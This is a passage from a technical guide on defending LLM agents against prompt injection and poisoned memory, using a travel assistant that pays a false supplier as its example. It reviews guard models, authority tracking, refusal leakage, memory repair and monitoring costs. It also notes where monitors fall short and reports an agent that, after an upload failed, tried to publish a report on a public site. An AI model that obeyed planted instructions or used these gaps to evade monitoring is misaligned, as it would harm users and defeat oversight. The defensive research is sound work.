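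Anthropic recommends a fixed prohibition, applied before the classifier runs, for any limit that must always hold. A limit the user states in conversation is weaker because the classifier has to find it in the transcript at each check, and compaction can remove the message. Fixed permissions are also risky. Even a narrow rule that allows one test command can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't foresee, and the classifier never examines the call. A newer setting prevents this by sending nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but adds delay.

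The classifier now reads a subagent's final report as well as its actions, and it reviews messages between agents before they are delivered. In many sessions, the review runs on the server as part of the ordinary request to the model. If the server gives no verdict on a call in auto mode, Claude Code blocks the call.

### Tying each argument to its authority

Auto mode checks whether the user wanted an action. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that checks what authorizes each part of the call. CXI is meant to stop "authority laundering", in which text that should serve only as evidence determines what the agent does. In the false supplier example, the assistant may quote the web page to the employee, but the page's text should not determine who gets paid.

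Checking that a call has the right format doesn't help. In all 192 cases of one test, a model limited to correctly formatted calls still got an unauthorised action through. CXI therefore marks the arguments that determine a call's effect as protected fields, $X$. Text that an outsider could have written or influenced, $W$, may fill such a field only through a typed release, $D$:

$$W \not\to X \quad \text{unless} \quad W \to D \to X$$

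A typed release is a value that trusted code has checked and approved for one particular field. For a hotel payment, the parts might look like this:

| Part of the call | Where it comes from | What authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee's account | The supplier table | The table, as a trusted record |
| Amount | An invoice sent by email | A typed release, after code has compared it with the booking |
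| Reference text | The same email | Nothing, because it is only copied as data |
| The payment itself | The employee's request | A permission that works once |

The runtime records the exact call and all its authorisations in a manifest, and computes the manifest's fingerprint. Before the call runs, a gate checks that every authorisation belongs to this manifest and uses up the call's single permission. For a payment, if someone changes the account after the check, the fingerprint no longer matches. The assistant also has no permission left to pay the same invoice again, even if it reads an email that leads it to try.

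Some tool call arguments are small programs, such as a database command or a change to source code. The same text can do different things in different places, so approving the text isn't enough. CXI has an adapter work out the exact effect, such as which files would change and how, and authorises that effect for the current state of the system.

The false supplier's account fails the check on the payee field because it came from a web page and nothing released it for that purpose. CXI also treats the field as untrusted if a planted email persuades the model to pick the wrong supplier from the company's own table, since the email influenced the choice even though the account number is genuine. To prevent this, an open-weight model can generate each protected field separately, from an input that contains only trusted data and values released for that field. With a rented model, one component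 reads the outside text and extracts typed facts, and a separate writer fills in the protected fields without reading that text, similar to the two-model pattern used for labels.

In a test with 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through the gate, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the runtime couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed effect wasn't authorised, and 35 because the agent acted with permission but didn't solve the task. A completion rate of 58 per cent is low enough to matter to a company, but refusals for lack of authorisation account for only 15 points of the 42-point shortfall.

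The perfect security result shows only that the gate enforced its policies, which could themselves be wrong. If trusted code wrongly releases a value, CXI counts the resulting call as authorised. A comparison with simpler designs is more informative, although Santos-Grueiro built the 20 attack cases himself. A version that checked the origin of arguments but not the permission for the call rejected 12 of the attacks. Another version, which limited permissions to particular fields but didn't record their use, rejected 10. The complete system rejected all 20 and allowed all six legitimate calls.

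Writing the policies takes a lot of work. In the study, covering 24 types of action required classifying 149 fields, 85 of them protected, and writing 141 tests for the code that checks values. A first audit found 18 mistakes, nine of them serious, including effects that nobody had marked as such and approvals that relied on ordinary language. The travel company would have to do the same work for every booking, mail and payment tool, and review its policies whenever a supplier added an argument to a tool.

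## Handling blocked actions and contaminated memory

After a check stops the payment to the false supplier, the employee still has no flight home and the false note is still in memory. The monitor's response affects whether the assistant finds a genuine supplier, gives up or tries to pay the same firm some other way. If the payment went through before anyone noticed, the company has to deal with the consequences as well as repair the memory.

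### Responses to an alert

| Response | What the assistant does next | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with a reason | Looks for a permitted way to rebook | The reason may reveal something private or help an attacker adjust the next attempt |
| Refuse silently | Carries on without a result | It may tell the employee that the booking exists |
| Ask for a revision | Writes a new plan, which the monitor checks | The text that misled it is still in its context |
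| Ask a person | Waits for an answer | People approve most requests |
| End the session | Stops | The employee loses the harmless part of the work too |

A silent refusal is rarely a good choice. If the reason is sensitive, the runtime can return a short standard message and keep the reason in the log.

When an action fails, an agent may try another way to do it. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Each new attempt needs the same checks as the first, and the number of attempts needs a limit. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

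MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system for recording where notes came from, has two narrower responses. It can remove the untrusted passages from the prompt and let the agent try again, or replace a single argument with a value from a trusted source. If the travel assistant took a known hotel's account number from an email, the runtime could replace it with the number from the supplier table. The false supplier isn't in the table, so the runtime would have no replacement and the payment would stay blocked.

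### Asking the agent to revise

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built TRIAD, a system that lets an agent revise its planned actions. Before each tool call, a guard model reads the user's request, the history and the proposed action. It writes a short analysis and chooses "proceed", "update" or "refuse". If it chooses "update", the system adds the analysis to the agent's context and asks for a new plan, which the guard checks again. The agent gets at most three revisions per step. If the guard approves none of them, the task ends without the call running. A refusal also ends the task.

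The researchers combined 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions. These are the results for the open model Qwen3-32B when the instructions were in tool results:

| Set-up | Successful attacks | User's task completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| ToolSafe, an earlier guard that gives short hints | 10.2% | 16.0% | 51.4% |
| TRIAD with an untrained guard | 4.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
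| TRIAD with its trained guard | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

The untrained guard could also choose "update", but the agent still refused most tasks. The option became useful only after the researchers trained the guard on 5,288 recorded runs that showed when a plan was worth saving.

TRIAD cut the rate of successful attacks from 74.45 to 10.42 per cent and raised task completion from 28.45 to 68.60 per cent, averaged over four agents and including attacks placed in the user's own request. The gain in task completion depends heavily on the agent, and is smaller for one that usually ignores planted instructions, because fewer of its tasks are disrupted in the first place. When the instructions were planted in tool results, GPT-5.1 completed 70.4 per cent of tasks without a guard and 72.8 per cent with TRIAD, while successful attacks fell from 27.4 to 11.4 per cent.

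Revision also makes the system somewhat less secure. The untrained guard let through about 5.5 per cent of attacks on average, roughly half as many as the trained one. SPA, the planning system described earlier, avoids this risk by allowing no second attempt. In TRIAD, 93 per cent of requests for revision were settled at the next check, so long exchanges were rare. But the main tests used fixed templates for the planted instructions, and an attacker who tailors the instructions to the guard might succeed more often. For the travel assistant, a revised payment should still have to pass the fixed rule on payees.

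### Choosing when to ask

When it isn't clear whether the employee wants an action, such as cancelling a hotel, asking may be the quickest way to find out. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small guard model to choose between carrying out an action, asking a person and refusing.

The guard gives the three choices probabilities $p_E$, $p_A$ and $p_R$. If refusal is the most probable, the action doesn't run. Otherwise the system compares the other two:

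$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

The action runs if $q_E$ is at least a threshold $\tau$; otherwise, a person decides. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a $q_E$ of about 0.67, so the action would run with $\tau = 0.5$, but a person would decide with $\tau = 0.7$. A company can therefore ask more often about payments than about calendar entries without retraining the guard. Changing the threshold cannot turn a refusal into permission. In the tests, the best balance was at $\tau = 0.78$ for a password manager and $\tau = 0.38$ for a support-ticket system.

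Safety Sentry made the right choice for 91.0 per cent of test actions and refused 92.7 per cent of those it should have refused. It asked unnecessarily about 5.05 per cent of the actions it could have run, and ran 4.96 per cent of those it should have asked about. The best general-purpose model reached 72.7 per cent accuracy, but it had no training on the study's labelling rules. On a mail service that was not in its training data, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85.4 per cent and its rate of unnecessary questions rose to 16.5 per cent. Over 50 harmless tool calls, that would mean about eight unnecessary questions instead of two or three.

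These figures measure the guard's choices, not how many tasks the agent completes or whether people answer the questions correctly.

The guard also reads stored notes about the user's preferences, so a user who has approved a routine action in advance gets fewer questions. Chen and colleagues included malicious notes in the training data, but these contained instructions to cross a hard safety limit. The note about the false supplier would look more like an ordinary advance approval. If the travel company used such a guard, the guard should read preferences from a store that the assistant can't write to.

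### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people review an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

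| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain why they missed so many, because even the early rate was low.

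With so many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. It is less clear how far the result applies outside the study. The testers had none of their own files to lose in the test environment, so they may have approved commands more readily than engineers would on their own systems. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful.

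The comparison may also overstate the classifier's performance. A dangerous command that suddenly replaces an ordinary one has little to do with the user's request, and the classifier checks for that mismatch. Mistakes that arise from a real task are harder to catch, and an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic was also studying its own product to support a decision to make it the default.

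Data from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

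Users approve 97 per cent of individual permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. They are unlikely to look closely at the thirtieth request to approve "pay_invoice". The travel assistant should therefore ask for approval rarely, and show the whole rebooking plan with the payee and where the payee's name came from.

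### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can leak information even if the monitor releases no data. Suppose instructions injected into an email lead the assistant to request a colleague's medical travel file, and the monitor refuses because the file is confidential. The refusal reveals that the file exists, and the assistant could mention this in a message to an outsider. A label check may not flag that message, because no text from the file entered the context.

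*Causality Laundering* addresses this with ARM, the Agentic Reference Monitor. ARM keeps a graph of tool calls, the data they returned and the calls it refused. When it refuses a call, it adds a node with the tool, arguments and reason, then links that node to the agent's next call. The link means the next call might have been different without the refusal. Before a call runs, ARM searches backwards through the graph and refuses the call if it finds such a link.

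In one test, the system with these links blocked a message that gave away what an earlier refusal had revealed. A version without them let the message through. This was one of only three scenarios, all built by hand, and the paper doesn't measure false alarms.

The rule is crude because nobody can tell from outside whether a refusal influenced the model. It links a refusal only to the next call, so it can miss a leak that comes several steps later. It can also block harmless calls. Taken literally, the rule refuses any call that follows a refusal, so one refusal could block every later call in the session. Revising the plan wouldn't help, because the first call of the revised plan would also be refused. A more practical version might link refusals only to calls that send data out, but for longer than one step.

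The wording of refusals can reduce the problem. If the assistant gets the same reply for a forbidden file as for one that doesn't exist, it learns little from either. The runtime can be more specific about rules that aren't secret, such as "payees must be in the supplier table", which helps the assistant revise its plan.

### Why deleting the note is not enough

Suppose the company had no payment check, and the finance department queries the payment a week after the assistant made it. By then, the note has left traces in several places:

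| Item | Origin | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is the approved supplier | Strike page, session 1 | Isolate it and keep a copy as evidence |
| "Use this firm for urgent rebooking. The employee prefers aisle seats." | Summary of older notes, session 9 | Isolate it and restore the seat preference from the employee's own message |
| A rebooking routine that ends by paying the firm | Written after session 21 | Isolate it |
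| A receipt for €640 | Payment in session 21 | Keep it for the accounts, but not as evidence of approval |
| A message recommending the firm to a colleague | Session 22 | Warn the colleague and check the colleague's assistant |
| The hotel's check-in time | The hotel's email, session 21 | Keep it |

If someone deletes only the first note, the summary and the routine will lead the assistant back to the same firm. The receipt, which exists only because of the false note, makes the firm look more legitimate.

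Such copies are common. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 conversation turns, and later memories could draw on earlier ones. Idan Habler, a researcher at Cisco, warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a single poisoned memory can also spread to other users and to subagents. He recommends recording where memories came from, giving them expiry dates and isolating bad ones quickly.

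Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is unreliable. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench* on 310 cases with 24 combinations of agent, memory software and model. The agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3 per cent of poisoned cases, but in only 56.1 per cent did they do so without losing any good memory they were required to keep. With GPT-5.5 as the model and A-MEM as the memory software, the success rate was 93 per cent in the agent OpenClaw and 24 per cent in HERMES. It therefore seems safer for the runtime to repair the memory, using its own records.

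### Repairing the travel assistant's memory

The company first isolates the note so that no search can return it, and blocks further payments to the firm. If nobody knows which note caused the payment, a tool like the one in *MemAudit* (2026) can rank suspect memories by estimating how each one affected the harmful behaviour and looking for unusual entries.

The next step is to trace what came from the note. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, do this with a graph that links memories to the claims, plans, tool calls and new memories that used them. Let $F$ be the set of faulty memories and $r(m)$ the point at which memory $m$ entered the record. The items that may be contaminated are everything reachable from those points:

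$$A_0 = \bigcup_{m \in F} \text{Reach}(r(m))$$

The method keeps the hotel's check-in time, because an item isn't contaminated just because it came later. It also keeps any item with independent support from a source outside $A_0$. The receipt can't provide such support, because it resulted from a contaminated payment. The method then deletes the faulty memories, isolates unsupported ones and reruns the steps needed for a corrected answer.

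The support check is too lenient for payments. One clean source is enough to save an item, even if that source supports only part of it. The summary from session 9 could survive because the employee did mention aisle seats. The company should require independent support for the payee itself.

The researchers tested the method on 150 cases, 49 of them about travel. They counted a case as recovered if the agent then gave a correct answer, and as recurring if the error came back when the agent retried the request with the repaired memory. The last column combines the two.

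| Repair | Recovered | Of these, recurred | Good memories kept | Recovered for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 19% |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 33% |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 68% |
| Trace and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 63% |
| Trace and rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 78% |

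Deleting the retrieved memories did worst on lasting recovery. Wang and colleagues emphasise the immediate recovery rate, on which their selective method leads, but a company with a poisoned memory probably cares more about lasting recovery (the last column). Rerunning nearly everything did best on that measure, although it took about 24 model calls per case instead of six. All the methods started with a list of the faulty memories, which a real company would first have to find.

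The test provides little evidence about derived notes such as the assistant's summary. Of 143 memories that might have been contaminated, 141 had enough support under the lenient rule, and the method isolated none.

Ding and colleagues point out that summaries often destroy the links a cleanup would need to follow. When the links are missing, the company can instead restore a snapshot, or saved copy of the memory. The snapshot has to predate session 1, since any later one contains the false note. Restoring it also removes five or six weeks of good notes, so the company would add back only those with a recorded clean source.

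*memorywire* (2026) reports a recovery test with 30 planted entries. Its score rewards removing false entries ($ER$), keeping useful ones ($UR$) and preventing the false ones from returning ($RR$):

$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \cdot RR$$

Doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. Recorded origins and rollback worked best. The content detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036 because the planted entries were plausible false statements. No automatic method could repair entries that mixed a false instruction with a true fact, such as the summary from session 9, without also losing good memories. *memorywire* isolates these mixed entries for a person to review.

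The last step is to review what the assistant did in the meantime. Restoring the memory doesn't bring back the €640 or unsend the message to the colleague. The company should list every action the assistant has taken since session 1 with a contaminated item in its context, including actions that looked successful. It can then dispute the payment, correct the message and find out whether other employees used the firm. Any rerun must use a test version of the payment tool, or it could pay the firm again.

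### What the logs must hold

Recovery depends on what the runtime recorded before anyone knew about the problem. ARM logs each allowed or refused call with its arguments, the reason for the decision and the result of each check. Each entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry invalidates everything after it. Someone who can rewrite the entire log could recalculate the fingerprints, so the latest one should also be stored on another machine.

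To repair memory, the company needs several more records:

- the notes and documents in the context at each step;
- the sources and earlier notes behind each new note, including merges and deletions;
- the outcome of each action, such as a payment reference;
- who approved an action, and what information the request showed them.

Missing links leave contaminated notes in use, while false links remove good ones.

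These records mostly need identifiers rather than full text. A monitor that stored everything it read would create a second collection of passport numbers, medical requests and private mail. People without access to the originals might be able to read the log, and if an employee asked to have personal data deleted, it would have to be removed from the log as well as the memory.

Deletion is already difficult without such a log. *Forget the Lineage* reports that deleted text can remain in database files, search indexes and backups, and that the memory software mem0 copied the old text of deleted memories into a history table. *MemCut* (2026) found that facts could often still be recovered from other entries after a deletion request.

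A privacy request also needs a stricter rule than a repair after memory poisoning. In a repair, a note derived from the poisoned content can stay if independent evidence shows that it is true. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if everything derived from the original message is also deleted, whether or not it is true.

A permanent log can still allow deletion if it holds fingerprints of the text and the text itself is stored elsewhere. When MemLineage deletes a memory, its log keeps the old fingerprint and adds a record of the deletion. The company can also encrypt each stored text with its own key and destroy the key when the text must be deleted, which makes copies in backups unreadable too.

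The two kinds of record can then be kept for different lengths of time. If the travel company deleted all its logs after 30 days, it could no longer trace the false supplier to the strike page, because the payment came five weeks later. It could delete the full text of pages and prompts after 30 days, but it should keep each page's address and the links between notes for as long as any note derived from that page remains in memory.

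## Measuring and limiting the cost of monitoring

A company could check every page, note and tool call that its travel assistant handles, but an employee stranded at an airport would have to wait for each check. Nearly all of this traffic is harmless, so the company would benefit from monitoring only occasionally. Every day, though, monitoring would delay work, use computing power, block some harmless actions and take up staff time to keep the monitor up to date. The company needs to measure each of these effects separately, because a change that reduces one can increase another.

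### Delay per task

Suppose a fast check examines every item and passes the unclear ones to a slower check. If the agent waits for both, the average delay per task is

$$D = n\,(t_1 + e\,t_2)$$

where $n$ is the number of items checked, $t_1$ the time the fast check takes, $e$ the share of items it passes on, and $t_2$ the time the slow check takes.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a monitor in which a small classifier learns from earlier runs what an agent's normal tool calls look like. The classifier considers the order of the calls and the source of each argument, then labels each new call as allowed, blocked or unclear. The monitor resolves some of the unclear calls by checking their arguments against a list of values from earlier harmless runs, and a language model judges the rest against the user's request.

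An average run in their tests had two calls to check, counting only calls that change something or send data out. The classifier passed on so few calls that the language model judged only 3.1 per cent, at 1.2 seconds each. The classifier and the list together took less than 10 milliseconds per run, so they barely affect the result:

$$D \approx 2 \times 0.031 \times 1.2 \approx 0.07 \text{ seconds}$$

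If the language model judged every call, the delay would be 2.4 seconds. If unclear calls occur independently, the average combines about 94 per cent of runs that have no noticeable delay with 6 per cent that wait at least 1.2 seconds.

The saving depends almost entirely on $e$. When hand-written detectors replaced the trained classifier, the language model judged 31 per cent of calls, which raises the delay to about 0.74 seconds. With the trained classifier, the share was 1.5 per cent for a travel agent and 15 per cent for a shopping agent, whose ordinary calls often use values from outside product listings.

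In these tests, the faster design was about as accurate as the slower one. The full system allowed 96.4 per cent of harmless runs and blocked 96.8 per cent of attacks, while the language model alone allowed 98.0 per cent and blocked 95.4 per cent. But when Sequeira and Iqbal tested the trained system on unseen tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it allowed only 64.4 per cent of harmless runs. The classifier saves time by deciding most calls alone, but on unfamiliar tasks it can give wrong answers with high confidence. A new booking tool could cause the same problem for the travel assistant.

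The 0.07 seconds also seems to leave out time the agent spends writing. Agent-Sentry adds fields to every tool where the agent must write the source of each argument. Generating that text takes time on every call, including calls the classifier allows immediately.

Some designs slow the agent down much more. On tasks from the same two benchmarks, runs took an average of 4.3 seconds with Agent-Sentry and 26.6 seconds with CaMeL, which uses two models.

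### Time and tokens for each check

The table below gives published timings from 2026. Besides the guard models StepGuard and Safety Sentry, it includes TS-Guard, which also judges tool calls, and LlamaGuard-3, an older guard model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

| Check | Unit | Time | Tokens written | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry's classifier and list | One run | Under 0.01 s | None | Not stated separately |
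| Agent-Sentry's language model | One judgement | 1.2 s | Not stated | Two RTX PRO 6000 |
| StepGuard (4 billion parameters) | One tool call | 0.60 s | 196 | Not stated |
| TS-Guard (7 billion) | One tool call | 0.92 s | 222 | Same set-up as StepGuard |
| Safety Sentry (4 billion) | One agent step | 1.57 s | 78 | One A40 |
| LlamaGuard-3 (8 billion) | One agent step | 0.15 s | 3 | One A40 |

These figures don't show which guard is fastest. StepGuard and Safety Sentry are the same size, yet StepGuard wrote two and a half times as many tokens in less than half the time. The difference must come largely from the hardware, the serving software or the length of the input. The two timings from the A40 are more comparable, and they differ mostly because LlamaGuard-3 writes only a verdict, while Safety Sentry also writes a reason and, in uncertain cases, a question for the user.

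A monitor's delay is often more informative as a share of the agent's time than as a number of seconds. Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard checked 4.22 calls in an average AgentDojo task. These checks took 2.53 seconds, or 7.24 per cent of the task's total time, which implies a task of about 35 seconds. Chen and colleagues compared Safety Sentry's 1.57 seconds with an agent step of 3.75 seconds, so the guard makes each step about 42 per cent longer. For a trip that takes 50 tool calls, it adds about 79 seconds.

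Waiting for people to answer questions can add more delay than the guard itself. If the employee takes two minutes to answer each of Safety Sentry's two or three unnecessary questions, that adds about five minutes to the trip, almost four times as long as the guard's own work takes.

TRIAD, which asks an agent to revise a bad plan, also adds delay because every revision requires a new plan from the agent and another check by the guard. Sun and colleagues list this as a limitation. In their tests with instructions planted in tool results, the guard asked for a revision in about 9 per cent of rounds, and most revisions needed only one attempt, so there was roughly one additional plan and check for every ten rounds. The travel assistant would probably need fewer, because most of its traffic contains no attack. To keep each check short, the researchers limited the guard to 512 tokens and switched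 off its separate reasoning, which also seemed to reduce false alarms.

The tokens in the table are only those the guards write. Guards that judge an action in context also read the conversation so far, and they read it again at every call. If each step adds $s$ tokens, then over $n$ steps the guard reads

$$s + 2s + \dots + ns = \frac{s\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

A guard that rereads the whole conversation at every step processes 637,500 tokens over 50 steps of 500 tokens each, although the finished conversation contains only 25,000. The agent rereads its history in the same way, so a guard of similar size could nearly double the computing for a long task. Storing earlier computation avoids much of this repeated work.

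### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Bhowmik measured how much four memory defences degraded an agent's performance on harmless conversations. The agent read the first 150 turns of five long conversations and stored memories from them. It then answered 255 questions, with the ten most similar memories in its context each time. For 55 of the questions, the correct response was to say that the conversation didn't contain the answer. Each set-up ran three times with the same model, memory software and questions, so only the defence differed between set-ups.

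One defence searched each turn for eight known attack phrases. Another was meant to block any turn that didn't come from the user, but the conversations didn't record where each turn came from, so it could never block anything. Its results were therefore a useful measure of random variation between runs. A third used a language model to judge whether each turn looked suspicious before the agent stored anything from it. The fourth, called the reranker, used the model to judge whether to trust each retrieved memory, without giving it the question or the turn that the memory came from.

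The table gives token overhead, the number of tokens the defence used divided by the number the undefended agent used. The last column covers the 200 questions that had an answer in the conversation, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets.

| Defence | Token overhead | Harmless items blocked | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack phrases | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 (includes zero) |
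| Origin check | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 (includes zero) |
| Suspicious turns | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) |
| Reranker | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) |
| All four | 4.5% | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) |

No defence detectably reduced accuracy, but the intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points either side of the estimate, so the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The 4.7-point gain is probably not a real benefit, because blocking a turn changes which memories the agent extracts from later turns, which can move the score by chance. Accuracy on one conversation was 9 points higher with the origin check, even though the check blocked nothing.

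Most of the reranker's mistakes also did not show up in the accuracy figures. It dropped only 2.2 per cent of the memories it judged, but with ten memories per question, 14.9 per cent of questions lost at least one. An outside annotator examined 50 of the dropped memories without knowing how dropping them had affected the answers. The memory's content justified only 2 of the 50 drops, and Bhowmik decided both because the annotator was unsure. Of the other 48 memories, 26 were relevant to the question. In only three of these cases did the agent give a wrong answer that it had got right without the reranker.

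The travel assistant might lose the memory of the employee's seat preference, which hardly matters, or of the fact that she uses a wheelchair. A company that measured only correct answers could miss both losses, so it should count wrongly withheld items as well as completed tasks.

The token overheads were low partly because each check read only a single turn or a short memory. A guard that reads the whole history would use many more tokens. The conversations were also easier to screen than an agent's usual input because they contained no web pages, receipts or error messages, which cause many of the false alarms in tests of text screens.

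### The model swap

An earlier version of the same study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. But its undefended agent answered with Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite, while the agent with the reranker answered with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, so the comparison measured the combined effect of the defence and the change of model.

Bhowmik separated the effect of the model from that of the reranker by running gpt-4o-mini without any defence. Changing the model alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and adding the reranker lowered it by another 1.5, so about two-thirds of the reported drop in accuracy came from the model. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero by itself. When both set-ups used gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the reranker made no measurable difference.

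If a company installs a monitor in the same week as a new model, it can't tell which one caused a change in performance. To measure the monitor's effect on performance, it should run the same harmless tasks with and without the monitor on one model, several times each. Comparing two separate groups of employees would take far more data. If the assistant normally completes 80 per cent of its tasks, reliably detecting a drop of 2 percentage points would take more than 6,000 tasks in each group.

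### Which harmless work gets blocked

Average error rates also don't show which tasks the errors affect. Zheng and colleagues sorted all 307 of StepGuard's false alarms in their tests of safety judgments. In 44 per cent, the agent had used a sensitive tool legitimately. In 26 per cent, it had met something suspicious but handled it safely. In 21 per cent, StepGuard had mistaken clumsy work, such as inefficient planning, for a danger.

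The travel assistant's most sensitive tools make payments and send mail. If its guard makes similar mistakes, the employee will get fare searches quickly but have trouble making the booking she needs. The company should report false alarms separately for each tool, because an overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent could mean that the guard almost never blocks a legitimate search but blocks one legitimate payment in ten.

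A false alarm also adds delay, because the agent has to plan again and the guard has to check the new plan. A faster but less accurate guard could therefore make the whole task slower.

### Checking in parallel

When several checks don't depend on each other, the runtime can start them all at once. The reranker needs ten verdicts for each question. If each took half a second, running them together would cut the total time from five seconds to about half a second. The number of tokens stays the same, but the company needs enough computing capacity for ten requests at a time.

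The runtime can also let the agent continue while a check runs. Suppose the assistant fetches the strike page, and a guard needs 1.57 seconds to screen it. The model can start reading the page immediately, because nothing it generates affects the outside world until the runtime carries out a tool call or shows the answer to the employee. If the model takes 3.75 seconds to produce its next step, the guard finishes first and the check adds no delay. If the guard flags the page, the runtime discards both the page and the unfinished step.

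This saves time but wastes computation whenever the guard raises an alarm. It is safe only if the runtime holds everything back, including text it would normally display word by word.

Starting a tool call before the verdict is riskier. A fare search changes nothing in the company's systems, but it can send private information to an outside website, and discarding the results afterwards doesn't retrieve that information. Payments and outgoing mail should always wait for the verdict.

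A guard that explains its decisions can save time by stating them early. Safety Sentry writes brief reasoning, then its decision, then a reason and possibly a question. Chen and colleagues point out that the decision is available before the rest is complete. The runtime could release an approved call as soon as the decision appears and store the reason when it arrives.

### Checking later or checking a sample

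A check that runs after the task adds no delay for the employee, but it can't stop a payment. It suits harm that takes time to develop. The false supplier stayed in the assistant's notes for five weeks before it caused a payment, so even a slow nightly review would have had many chances to find it. If the runtime keeps new notes out of later sessions until the review is finished, the main drawback is that useful notes also arrive a day late.

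StepGuard can check a whole finished run at once instead of checking each call separately. On 100 hand-labelled runs, it correctly classified 88 per cent of the unsafe runs and 76 per cent of the safe ones. With the same error rate on safe runs, a company with 1,000 harmless sessions a month would have about 240 false alarms to review. Zheng and colleagues built the test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, so the overall accuracy of 82 per cent is a poor guide to accuracy on normal traffic.

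Sampling reduces the cost in proportion to the share of items checked. If the company checks a random tenth of the assistant's tool calls, it uses about a tenth of the computing, but any single harmful call has a 90 per cent chance of escaping inspection. Repeated attacks are easier to catch this way. The chance of inspecting at least one of $k$ harmful calls is

$$1 - 0.9^k$$

or about 65 per cent for ten calls. The guard may still misjudge the calls it inspects. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often something goes wrong and a poor way to prevent a particular payment.

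Varying the checks by risk makes more sense. Suppose a trip takes 40 searches, eight messages or bookings, and two payments. At StepGuard's speed, checking all 50 calls would take 30 seconds, and checking only the ten with serious consequences would take six. The company could check a sample of the searches, mainly to find out whether they are as harmless as it assumes. The sample has to be random, because an attacker who can predict which searches will be checked can avoid detection.

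### Reusing cached computation

Language models can avoid repeating work when the start of a prompt stays the same. A model computes a set of numbers for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and those before it, so the server can cache them. If the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the server loads the stored numbers and processes only the new part.

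Agents benefit a lot from prefix caching because each request usually repeats the whole conversation and adds a little at the end. Guard models can benefit too if the fixed instructions come first, the history next and the new tool call last. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues publish for StepGuard puts the list of available tools after the tool call under review. That list rarely changes, but the server has to process it again for every check because the text before it is different each time. Moving the list to the front would save computation, though StepGuard would need new tests and perhaps retraining, since its accuracy may depend on the old order.

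Changing earlier text invalidates the cache from that point onward. Suppose a conversation is 60,000 tokens long and the strike page begins at token 8,000. If the monitor removes one sentence near the start of the page, the server can reuse only the first 8,000 tokens or so. Nearly all of the remaining 52,000 are unchanged, but the server has to process them again because the stored numbers for each one depended on the deleted sentence.

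If a page turns out to be malicious after it has entered the conversation, removing it is usually worth one slow request, even though it invalidates the cache. Appending a warning keeps the cache intact but leaves the malicious text in the conversation.

In Codex, tool descriptions come at the beginning of the prompt, so removing a payment tool's description halfway through a conversation would invalidate almost the entire cache. The runtime can instead leave the description in place and refuse any call to the tool, which is just as safe if the refusal is a fixed rule. The model may then waste a step requesting a payment it can't make.

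Two-stage guards can also use the cache. Both stages of Claude Code's auto mode read the same input, so if the second stage's extra instruction comes at the end, the server can reuse nearly everything it cached for the first stage.

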